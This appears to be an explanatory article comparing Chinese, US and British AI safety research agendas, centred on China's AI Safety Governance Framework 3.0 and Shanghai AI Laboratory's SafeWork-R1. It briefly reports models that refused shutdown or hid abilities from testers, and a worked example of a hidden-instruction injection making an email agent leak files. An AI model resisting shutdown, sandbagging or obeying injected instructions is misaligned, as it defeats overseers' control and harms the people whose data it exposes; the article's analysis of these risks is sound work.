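# Chinese, US and British national agendas for technical AI safety research compared

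## Choosing which documents and institutions to compare

Technical AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can go wrong and how to build, test and run them so that they go wrong less often. It covers what a model has learned to do, whether it does what its developers intended, how easily an attacker can turn it to another use, and whether a person can stop it. Laws, liability rules and export controls fall outside it, though government documents often discuss them alongside technical research.

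Companies and universities do much of the technical AI safety research, but governments steer some of it through official documents, public institutes and grants. The priorities that a state sets or backs in these ways make up its national agenda. The Chinese, US and British agendas are each spread across several bodies and many texts, so a comparison has to start by choosing which texts to use.

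Four terms recur in all three agendas. Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and goals and what its developers and users intend, and misalignment is the lack of that match. Britain's AI Security Institute frames the research question as how reliably AI systems behave as intended. Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily regain control. A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) lists cyberattack, persuasion, autonomy, self-replication, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among these capabilities. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do.

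Dangerous capabilities, misuse, misalignment and loss of control are easy to confuse. A model that can write working malware has a dangerous capability, whether or not anyone uses it. If the model writes malware because a criminal asked, that is misuse. If it writes malware to finish a harmless task, against its user's wishes, that is misalignment, and if nobody can then stop it, people have lost control. An evaluation that finds the ability does not show whether the model is inclined to use it.

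### Who sets the priorities, and with what force

China's regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which can bind companies. Firms whose recommendation, deepfake or generative AI services could mobilise the public must file their algorithms and security assessments with it, according to Siddiqui and colleagues. The CAC also has softer influence through National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls China's most influential AI standards body. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and has replaced it every September since. It developed the current version, 3.0, under CAC guidance with one of the CAC's own technical centres, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, other institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice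 of the release.

The Framework is not law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on version 2.0, calls it a "toolbox" and says that yearly updates help the CAC, which has been in no hurry to issue new binding rules, maintain its influence. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, accepted that version 3.0 is not mandatory but said regulators can measure companies against it during inspections. Chinese developers therefore have reason to read it closely.

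Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) have all tested models for safety. Their own papers are better evidence of research priorities than anything issued by the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network to which they belong. CnAISDA does not appear set up to test models itself. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its leaders have credibly claimed state backing, but its exact relationship with the state is unclear. Its standing may also be slipping. Geopolitechs expected the newer World AI Cooperation Organization to take over as China's main international vehicle, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names that organisation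 as a platform for cooperation.

The choice is simpler for Britain. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests leading models before and after release, does its own research, funds outside research, and reports its findings to ministers. Companies give it access through collaboration. Its research agenda commits only its own staff and grant money.

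The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a notice of December 2025, gives the clearest short account of its work. The centre has seventeen tasks under President Trump's AI Action Plan, including security research, national security evaluations and voluntary standards, and companies take part by choice. In June 2026 the centre still had no statute of its own, so its tasks could change with the administration's wishes. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee had just advanced a bill to write the centre into law.

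The administration has recently drawn the centre closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials were to move there. In November, an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Even so, anyone studying the American research agenda in late 2026 has to rely on older texts and allow for their age.

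### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", meaning freedom from accidents and harm, and "security", meaning protection from attack and from threats to the state. The phrase in the Framework's title, *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), can therefore be translated as "AI safety" or "AI security". To a British or American researcher, the first suggests models that misbehave, and the second suggests hackers, spies and stolen models.

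Translators have rendered 安全 as both "safety" and "security". TC260's own English title for its framework uses "Safety". Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024), an English report on the first version, uses "security governance" in its headline but later mentions a principle about being prudent "to ensure safety". The law firm Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* uses "Security". ITHome's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) includes the bilingual text of a Chinese industry pledge, in which the word is translated as "Security and Safety".

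The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", and TC260 uses it in both senses in Framework 3.0. The framework tells readers to hold firmly to the *anquan* bottom line, and the risks it associates with that line are dangers to the public's lawful rights, the public interest, national security (*guojia anquan*) and the survival of humanity. Its catalogue of *anquan* risks includes both models that invent facts and foreign export controls that cut off chips. If the word were always translated as "safety", an English reader would miss the export controls, and if it were always "security", the invented facts would look out of place. It is better to translate sentence by sentence and to show the Chinese word wherever both readings are possible. The English terms overlap too, since Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name but kept alignment on its list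 of research areas.

### Five questions for every document

The terms that agendas share or omit are therefore weak evidence of shared priorities or gaps. Five questions are more useful for comparing them.

1. Which risk do the writers have in mind? "Cybersecurity" may mean an attack on a model, an attack that a person carries out with a model's help, or an attack that a model launches by itself. Framework 3.0 has separate entries for all three.
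2. Which property do they want the system to have? Governments can fear the same harm and ask for different things. Siddiqui and colleagues found Chinese testers treating dangerous chemistry as forbidden content, so that a good model is one that does not produce it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI asked how much a model adds to what a person could already find on the internet.
3. How do they measure that property? Counting forbidden answers is one method. Comparing what people manage with and without the model is another, and the same model may pass one test and fail the other.
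4. Who does the work? CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state broadcaster's report, has government improving rules, standards and monitoring under Framework 3.0 while companies build *anquan* requirements into every step from design to withdrawal. UK AISI employs the researchers itself or gives them grants.
5. Whom does the text bind? A CAC regulation binds companies. The Framework guides them, with a regulator looking on. A research agenda binds, at most, the institute that wrote it.

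People tend to skip the last two questions, perhaps because the answers are seldom in the passage they want to quote.

### How comparisons go wrong

The most common mistake is to compare a regulator's risk list with a research plan. Framework 3.0 includes badly labelled training data and the AI Security Institute's list of research areas does not, but this doesn't show that China worries about the problem and Britain doesn't. TC260 wrote the Framework as a catalogue of risks for developers, operators and users. The British list gives examples of what one institute studies, and other British bodies may well work on data problems. Haynes Boone's comparison of the first Framework with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is fairer because both are voluntary guidance on risk. The British agenda is better compared with the research of an institution like Shanghai AI Laboratory.

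Old versions of a document are just as misleading. TC260 revised its standard for generative AI services more than once in 2024. One version mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues note that a later draft did not. Two careful analysts using different versions could therefore have reported opposite things about Chinese standard-setters that year.

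Word counts can be a misleading way to compare documents. The US government now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", according to Terrill (2026), *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, which also reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. A count of "artificial intelligence" in federal documents would therefore make it look as if American interest had collapsed in the autumn of 2026. A count of *anquan* in Chinese texts would exaggerate their attention to risk, because the word appears in TC260's name, in the title of the Framework and in its page headers.

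The fourth mistake is to take a think tank's paper for state policy. In January 2026 CAICT, a research institute with ties to the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), or "AI Safety Governance Research Report". Its title is the same as the Framework's except for the last words. The report sets out an action framework for industry, and in the copyright notice CAICT asks anyone who uses the report's views to credit the institute. It is good evidence of what well-placed Chinese researchers think, but its publication does not make it state policy. The opposite mistake also occurs. Digital Policy Alert's database entry on version 2.0, *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Governance Framework*, lists the policy instrument as "cybersecurity regulation", which makes a technical document look like a binding rule.

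### The 2025 study of US and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of this kind so far, though it covered governance in general rather than research agendas. In April 2024 they gathered 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, and researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original. The government texts came from Digital Policy Alert and from a 2023 survey of Chinese AI safety by the consultancy Concordia AI. The team added company white papers and the technical reports that accompany new models. They kept mostly to texts from 2023 onwards and left out local rules, court decisions, international declarations and think-tank reports, except for two Chinese draft AI laws by scholars.

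The team adapted its coding scheme from AGORA, a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that sorts AI documents by the risks and governance measures they deal with. AGORA labels whole documents, but the team labelled individual passages, allowed more than one label per passage, and added categories for dangerous capabilities and the use of AI to improve safety. This produced 430 quotations, 241 Chinese and 189 American. Two authors then independently graded how much the Chinese and American material overlapped on each topic and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some agreement with clear differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

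| Overlap | Risks | Governance approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Limited transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing different parties together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness (failure in unusual conditions); bias; lack of interpretability (people cannot tell how a model reaches its output); dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing (attacking a system to find its faults) |
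| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; information disclosure; input controls; liability; pilots and testbeds |

The pattern is encouraging for cooperation, but less so on the most severe risks. Agreement was strongest on ordinary product qualities. Agreement on dangerous capabilities was graded "moderate", but it varied widely by topic. Overlap was quite strong on chemical and biological weapons, and there was some on cyberattack. There was little Chinese attention to persuasion, and only scattered Chinese concern about models that copy themselves or escape oversight.

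The make-up of the sample weakens the grades. Companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese quotations, nearly half, but only 22 of the 189 American ones. The US executive branch supplied 161, or 85 per cent, many of them from Biden's order. The study therefore largely compares Chinese corporate white papers with an American presidential order, and some of the differences it found may be between companies and governments rather than between China and the United States. The team did not calculate how often coders agreed, the usual check on such labelling, and relied instead on discussion and an editor's spot checks. The team acknowledges most of this, and also warns that documents may not show how rules work in practice and that a topic with common ground is not necessarily the most useful one to discuss.

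Being out of date weakens the study more than its method does. President Trump rescinded the Biden order, the study's main American text, before the paper came out. The study also predates every version of the Framework, in which TC260 now makes preventing loss of control one of its five governing principles and describes models that refused to shut down. Chinese concern about this risk was scattered in 2024 and is now official guidance. The study does not cover Britain.

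## Reading China's AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's Framework came too late for the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, but it is now the central Chinese text on AI risk. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week. The Chinese text fills the first 48 pages of the file, and an official English version follows. Reading both helps, because the English is inconsistent. The third class of risk has one name in Chinese, 衍生安全风险, but TC260 translates it as "secondary safety risks" in one heading and "derivative safety risks" in another. The English headings also use "safeguards" for all technical measures, whereas British and American researchers mostly use the word for measures that stop people from misusing a model.

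The Framework has five parts: principles, a classification of risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for people who develop, deploy, run or use AI. Three appendices cover risk grading, agents (AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools) and trustworthy AI. Xinhua describes the core logic as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". In practice, a company finds the risks that apply to its product, grades them, and takes the matching measures. The classification fills about eleven pages and the technical countermeasures about six. The appendix on agents and the guidelines fill nine pages each.

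### The five principles

TC260's statement of aims gives development and safety equal weight, but then calls the innovative development of AI the first priority. The same tension appears in the first principle, under which regulators should be tolerant of new technology but must act promptly when a risk crosses the *anquan* bottom line. They should also use "sandboxes", supervised trials in which a company can make mistakes while the risk stays contained.

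The second principle is that officials should grade risks, match their measures to the grade and keep pace with the technology. The third is to combine technical measures with management and divide responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. The fourth concerns international cooperation. The fifth is to keep AI under human control through law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

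TC260 calls for research in only one line of the principles, where it wants active study of shared rules for handling catastrophic AI risks. That work is as much legal and diplomatic as technical.

### Three classes of risk

The AI Safety Governance Framework groups risks by their source. Inherent risks come from defects in the technology itself, whether in the model, algorithm, data, chips or surrounding software. Application risks arise when people use AI wrongly, carelessly or maliciously. Derivative risks are effects on society at large, for example on its structure, environment or ethics, and include the possibility of AI escaping human control.

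The inherent class has seventeen entries under four headings. The data heading has the most, with seven. These include training data of unclear origin, careless labelling, and attackers who poison a knowledge base or an agent's memory. Another covers synthetic data, meaning data generated by AI systems or other programs. TC260 warns that if developers keep mixing it into training sets without filtering it, the model loses rare cases and its errors build up.

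The entry on unreliable safety mechanisms is more interesting to researchers. TC260 attributes the problem partly to insufficient alignment during training, which means a model doesn't properly learn its safety rules. It also criticizes both closed and open models. A closed model's developer designs the safety rules alone, so outsiders struggle to audit them and users cannot adjust them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safety rules, and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy.

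The heading on computing facilities covers both technical and political risks. A flaw or backdoor in a chip or scheduling platform could let an attacker alter a model, steal its parameters or hijack a training run. Faulty software components, including the plug-ins that agents call, pose similar risks. In the supply-chain entry, TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software, tools and services. It names no country, though the description fits American controls on chip sales to China. A laboratory can develop ways to find backdoors, but it can do little about an export ban except help build a domestic substitute, which is industrial policy rather than safety research.

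The application class begins with agents, and its four agent entries follow the course of a task:

- **Identity and permissions.** An attacker steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misreads what the user wants, drifts from the task, or has its goal hijacked.
- **Tool use.** Someone tampers with a tool or with the data that the tool returns, or the agent overloads it.
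- **Memory.** The agent keeps things it should not, remembers them wrongly, or lets an attacker corrupt or steal them.

Embodied AI, which acts through a physical machine such as a robot or a vehicle, also has four entries. One is that a false signal, a blocked view or a sudden change of light can make a machine misjudge its surroundings. Another is that a model's invented facts, a sensor error or a hardware failure may cause injury and damage in places like factories and operating theatres. A third covers contact with people, including emotional dependence on lifelike machines and the question of who is responsible for an accident. The last covers groups of machines, such as warehouse fleets, where a fault in one machine or interference from a hostile machine that has joined the group can spread until the whole system stops. Cyberattack has its own heading after these.

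### What each version added

The framework's structure has changed less than its version numbers suggest. TC260 intended its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. Geopolitechs credits the CAC with orchestrating the release. Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who explained the new version on state television, says version 1.0 focused on inherent and application risks. His account also appears in English in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

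Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Wen says it added derivative risks, such as effects on jobs and ethics, and principles for trustworthy AI. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert to China, says the committee kept the overall structure and that the two main changes were a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, attributes the revision to how fast AI had developed over the year.

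There was also a diplomatic reason. An expert surnamed Hong told China Daily that version 2.0 brought China closer to international norms by responding to widely shared ideas such as trustworthy AI. The principles for trustworthy AI remain as the third appendix of version 3.0. This is probably where Chinese and foreign wording come closest, so similar wording there is weak evidence about what Chinese researchers work on.

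TC260 explains its reasons for version 3.0 in the preface. Models can now plan longer tasks, hold more in memory and reason through harder problems, and companies have turned these abilities into work assistants, personal assistants and phones with built-in agents. AI has gone from answering questions to carrying out tasks. Wen calls this a structural shift in governance. He argues that people in the internet era projected the real world into cyberspace, whereas agents now act from cyberspace on the real world. This is why version 3.0 has separate headings for agents and embodied AI, and a long appendix on agents.

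In the preface, TC260 also warns that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It says people should watch whether the pace and direction of change will outrun human foresight and control. The preface does not define the trend or propose a way to measure it, and none of the seventeen inherent risks is about it. A laboratory acting on the warning would first have to turn it into a research question.

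Another addition concerns open-source models. In the television interview that 华侨网 reprinted, the presenter points to version 3.0's red lines on downloading and using them. Wen answers that there is no fixed balance between safety and innovation. Developers should take stricter measures where they find a high risk, and regulators can relax the requirements where the risk is lower.

### Grading risks and choosing measures

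Wen's answer depends on a way to tell high risks from low ones. TC260 grades risk on three dimensions: the scenario in which people use the system (roughly, what is at stake), its level of intelligence (roughly, how capable it is), and the scale of its use (roughly, how many people it reaches).

Another Chinese body, CAICT, proposed different criteria in November 2025. It would rank risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Concordia AI. A very severe harm can therefore rank low if experts think it unlikely to happen soon, as loss of control does in CAICT's ranking.

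TC260's dimensions are easier for a regulator to apply because an inspector can judge them from facts about a product, without estimating the odds of a disaster. They work less well for a powerful model with few users. Ten people with a dangerous system can do great harm, but the system would rate low on scale, so its grade would depend on how much weight intelligence carries. Grading by scenario and scale also assumes a product in use. A hospital can grade a diagnostic tool this way, but a science ministry could not use the dimensions to decide whether interpretability or robustness research deserves more money.

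Once a company has identified and graded its risks, it can look for technical countermeasures, which the framework groups into the same three classes as the risks. The countermeasures for derivative risks take up only about a page, perhaps because engineers have few remedies for lost jobs or changing customs. CNR reports that the emphasis across all three classes is on building the capacity to test systems, identify content and trace problems to their source. Companies should also have internal rules and emergency procedures to find faults, locate their causes and deal with them.

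Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CNR that the content and setting of tests should change as the technology does. Li described a process in which a company assesses itself, an outside body verifies the result, and regulators check again or carry out spot checks. This process gives Chinese testing organisations a practical reason to develop better methods, whether or not the Framework is binding.

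### A worked example: the company email agent

Suppose a company lets an agent manage its staff's email. The agent reads incoming messages, looks up customers in a database, drafts replies and sends the routine ones by itself. It runs on a model the company rents from a developer and uses a few plug-ins.

The company first matches possible failures to the Framework's entries. The measures in the table's last column are ordinary engineering practice, not TC260's wording.

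| What could go wrong | Where it belongs in Framework 3.0 | A measure that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A message contains hidden instructions, and the agent forwards confidential files | Inherent: injection attack. Application: reasoning and planning | Test the agent with hostile messages; block it from sending files outside the company |
| The agent's login opens every mailbox, including the director's | Application: identity and permissions | Give the agent its own login, with access only to what the task needs |
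| A plug-in returns false details about a customer | Inherent: components. Application: tool use | Vet plug-ins; check their output against the database |
| The agent repeats salary details from one conversation in another | Application: memory | Limit what it stores and delete it on a schedule |
| The agent invents a delivery date | Inherent: "hallucination", or made-up output | Have a person approve any message that makes a promise |

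The framework lists the hidden instructions under two classes of risk, which affects who has to act. As an inherent weakness of the model, they are the responsibility of the developer, who can train the model to resist them, though training does not catch every attempt. As a risk of the agent in use, they are the responsibility of the company using the agent, which can restrict what a deceived agent is able to do. It is sensible to do both. A company that read only the entries on agents would miss the model's weakness and might never think to question its supplier about it.

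The next step is to grade the risk by scenario, level of intelligence and scale. The scenario is mild at a florist's shop, where the worst outcome may be a lost order, but at a hospital the same software handles medical records, and the scenario alone calls for more care. If independence counts as part of intelligence, an agent that only drafts replies should rate lower on that criterion than one that also sends them. Scale depends on whether one considers the florist or the firm that sells the agent. The florist has four mailboxes, but the firm may have forty thousand customers, and a flaw in its product would reach all of them at once.

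The company can therefore lower its risk by turning off automatic sending, which makes the agent less independent and reduces the controls it needs. If it keeps the feature, it should consult the countermeasures for inherent and application risks, the guidelines on deployment and operation, and the agent appendix. The framework has separate guidelines for the company's staff, as users, and for the model's developer.

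AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a separate Chinese report that gives an idea of what stricter controls on agents look like. The report deals mainly with everyday operational failures, such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but it also includes limits on the scope and autonomy of an agent's behaviour and mechanisms for intervening in a running system. For the email agent, those might be an hourly cap on the messages it sends and a switch that suspends its login.

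### Work for companies and work for researchers

Most of the Framework, like almost everything in the email example, consists of work for companies. Recording where training data came from, writing complete labelling rules, restricting logins and keeping an emergency plan all take effort, but none of them requires new research.

The framework's research problems, which would be recognisable in any country, appear mostly in its descriptions of risks, at points where the drafters concede that nobody has a full remedy. On invented facts, TC260 writes that the theory and techniques for machines to perceive and understand the world still need a breakthrough. On interpretability, it notes that the opaque reasoning of deep learning makes faults hard to correct and responsibility hard to trace. It also describes models that concealed their abilities from testers, and concludes that such behaviour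 creates new problems for controlling and interrupting AI and for keeping safety tests valid.

Officials have been more specific when talking to reporters. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CNR that China still needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He also wanted better technical means for handling risks that span more than one area of law, such as data security and personal information protection.

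The Framework falls short of a research agenda. A research agenda normally ranks its problems and assigns staff or money to solve them, but Framework 3.0 has no heading devoted to either. Its research and development guidelines cover how developers should build models safely. The document is not binding, so no laboratory has to take up the problems in it.

The committee's cybersecurity background has also shaped the framework's contents. All four entries on agents involve attackers who steal credentials, hijack goals, poison tools or corrupt memories. These entries give less room to agents that go wrong without an attacker, although the inherent class has an entry on models that depart from expected behaviour. Alignment specialists would probably have focused on the agent's own goals and given attackers less space.

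The Framework is, however, more than paperwork for companies. The Carnegie Endowment reads version 2.0 as a comprehensive statement of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks and their remedies, and research institutes also helped to write version 3.0. If a problem appears in the Framework, one can be fairly confident that the Chinese state officially recognises it. Only papers, budgets and staff lists can show whether anyone is working on it.

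The Framework probably influences research mostly through technical standards. When the first version came out, SESEC expected new Chinese standards largely to follow its basic elements. TC260's 2026 work plan made agent safety one of six priorities for AI safety standards, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A report on agents summarised in the newsletter proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. They cover such things as testing the security of agents, connecting agents to one another and classifying their uses. Researchers will have to develop a working test for agents before there can be a standard for testing them.

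## Reading the work of Shanghai AI Laboratory and China's safety research network

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the Chinese institution best equipped to build such tests. It trains its own large models, including the InternLM language models, and runs OpenCompass, a testing platform with hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, their notes from Shanghai's annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) link training to testing, because people who train large models also learn how evaluation goes wrong, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data.

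Shanghai's acting mayor unveiled the laboratory at the 2020 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (He, 2020, *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC*). The *Profile* by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, describes it as a "New R&D Institute", the Chinese term for state-backed research bodies with more commercial freedom than a university. Zhou Bowen, who has led it since July 2024, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and then ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com.

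The laboratory helps set official research priorities as well as following them. In 2025 it joined Shanghai's science commission in inviting proposals for basic research on large models for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. The grants were 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) for a one-year project, according to NYU Shanghai's *2025 STCSM Special Program on Fundamental Research*. The first research direction listed was robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills, which is capability research.

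Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies like Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings influence regulatory approval. It also has a conflict of interest, because it builds models that compete with the ones it tests.

### The AI-45° Law

Zhou often complains that work on capability has outpaced work on safety. *Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a position paper Zhou co-wrote, proposes that capability and safety should ideally improve at the same rate, following a 45° line on a graph of safety against capability. The rule allows some deviation, but the paper places current AI well below the line.

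Yang and colleagues place the far lower right of the graph, where a model is very capable and not very safe, beyond what they call the red lines. They take five of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists: self-replication or self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception. A yellow line gives earlier warning, and models above it would need much stricter checks than the basic testing required below it. The idea builds on the "responsible scaling" policies of companies such as the American developer Anthropic.

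The rule also treats excessive caution as a mistake. *R²AI* (2025) restates the rule in a form in which a model below the line risks catastrophic misalignment, while one above it may hold up innovation unnecessarily. This closely matches official policy. Singer and colleagues note that China's 2023 regulation on generative AI calls for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, and the 45° line represents roughly the same balance.

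The law is a weak measuring tool because the angle of a line depends on the scales of the axes, and Yang and colleagues give neither axis a unit. Two laboratories could therefore plot the same model and disagree about which side of the line it is on.

The roadmap that goes with the law sorts safety research into three layers. The layers borrow from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, which goes from noticing a pattern, to predicting the effect of an intervention, to imagining what would have happened otherwise. In the "approximate alignment" layer, developers use data to fit a model to human values, for example by training it on good answers or making it forget private information. In the "intervenable" layer, people can inspect and correct the model's reasoning, so Yang and colleagues put human feedback, interpretability and adversarial training there. A model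 in the "reflectable" layer would examine its own decisions, predict their consequences and compare them with the alternatives.

Yang and colleagues then define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. Higher levels depend more on the reflectable layer. In late 2024 they put most leading models at the perception level and OpenAI's o1-preview at the reasoning level.

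*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a friendly but unsparing newsletter essay, questions how the roadmap sorts research into layers. Unlearning often works by fine-tuning a model away from bad behaviour, which is similar to training on human feedback, yet the roadmap puts the two in different layers. Interpretability and the supervision of AI that is more capable than its supervisors are research goals, not finished techniques. The essay concludes that the roadmap mostly points to areas that could help. That seems fair, though the same is true of many research agendas.

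### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

Zhou says he wants to move from making AI safe, by repairing finished models, to making safe AI. SafeWork is the laboratory's main attempt to do this. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that accepts text and pictures and reasons in writing before it answers. The team built it by further training Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

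Much of this training was reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a reward for good answers. The team trained three "verifier" models to assign the rewards. For the safety verifier, people sorted sample answers into six categories, including unsafe, safe with a warning, and unnecessary refusal. The team trained the value verifier on about 80,000 examples of moral conflict, covering more than 70 kinds of situation that it had worked out with scholars in the humanities and social sciences. The knowledge verifier penalised lucky guesses by treating a right answer as a bad one if the model gave it with low confidence.

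The training had four stages:

1. The team fine-tuned the model on long worked examples of reasoning, some of which came from stronger models.
2. It used reinforcement learning to improve general ability, and then trained safety, values and general ability together. The order mattered because models tend to lose their safety training when they go on to harder tasks. The reward was a weighted sum, *w*₁*R*(visual focus) + *w*₂*R*(helpfulness) + *w*₃*R*(format) + *w*₄*R*(task), with weights of similar size so that no one aim would dominate.
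3. It taught the model to reason more briefly, because reasoning models often write unsafe material on the way to a safe answer. On general questions the algorithm split sample answers into a longer and a shorter half. It raised the score of each shorter answer by 2.5 per cent of the longer half's average reward, and cut that of each longer answer by 2.5 per cent of its own reward.
4. It trained the model to search for outside information and to report its confidence. The algorithm automatically put more weight on reliable confidence whenever a measure of it fell below 0.9, and less when it rose above.

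The team also added controls that act while the model is writing. At each step the model generates four continuations, which other models score for safety, values and knowledge. A small module weights the scores for each question. On 1,000 of the laboratory's own prompts, this raised the safety score from 77.1 to 93.8, which suggests that training had left gaps. Users can also edit the model's written reasoning and have it answer again. These controls belong to the intervenable layer of the roadmap.

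### What the scores show

The table gives the team's published percentage scores. The last column has the best result among Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen base model | SafeWork-R1 | Best of the four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests that use pictures | 70.4 | 92.0 | 82.1 |
| MSSBench | Telling safe from unsafe situations in pictures | 53.8 | 74.8 | 70.5 |
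| SIUO | Harmless-looking inputs that can lead to unsafe answers | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 |
| XSTest (safe part) | Answering harmless questions instead of refusing | 91.2 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAMES | Values, under hostile Chinese-language prompts | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 |
| M³oralBench, judging | Moral judgement | 58.4 | 68.1 | 74.4 |
| M³oralBench, classification | Sorting moral problems by type | 48.1 | 54.6 | 74.7 |
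| M³oralBench, response | Moral quality of replies | 75.7 | 70.9 | 86.8 |

The abstract claims an average improvement of 46.54 per cent on safety benchmarks. This must be a relative gain, because the average score on the first four tests rose from 63.4 to 89.2, or 25.8 points. The improvement over the base model is still large, and the model did not achieve it by refusing everything, since it answered 99.2 per cent of the harmless questions. The models it was compared with date from 2024 and 2025, so its ranking against them no longer means much.

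There are two reasons to discount the safety gains somewhat. The team matched the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to those of the evaluation benchmarks, so the verifier gave rewards based on the same categories of harm that the benchmarks test. Chao Yang, the lead author of the 45° paper, also co-wrote MM-SafetyBench.

SafeWork-R1's results on values are mixed. It has the best overall average only because it scored so well on FLAMES. It scored below all four competing models on moral judgement and classification, and its moral replies were worse than those of the model it was built from.

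General ability improved by an average of 13.45 per cent across seven benchmarks. The team presents the combined gains as evidence for the 45° Law, but the relative gain on safety was more than three times as large. The model's safety might have been catching up with its general ability, or the difference might just reflect the choice of tests.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a more basic objection. By "safety by design", researchers usually mean new kinds of system that are easier to inspect or that come with mathematical guarantees, but SafeWork-R1 was trained in a fairly standard way, with more emphasis on safety in the rewards. Other SafeWork papers are about checking AI-written code, reducing invented facts and saving computing power, which matter to anyone running a product but have less to do with the red lines.

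### CnAISDA and the Beijing groups

CnAISDA, the network to which the laboratory belongs, started as a response to foreign AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced theirs at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. In June 2024, several Chinese scientists on a conference panel in Beijing said they would welcome a Chinese one. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up competing institutes, and a few websites claimed to represent China's institute. China was absent when institutes from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in November 2024. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) presents CnAISDA as a bid to join such international discussions. CnAISDA's founders launched it in Paris in February 2025, alongside the AI summit there.

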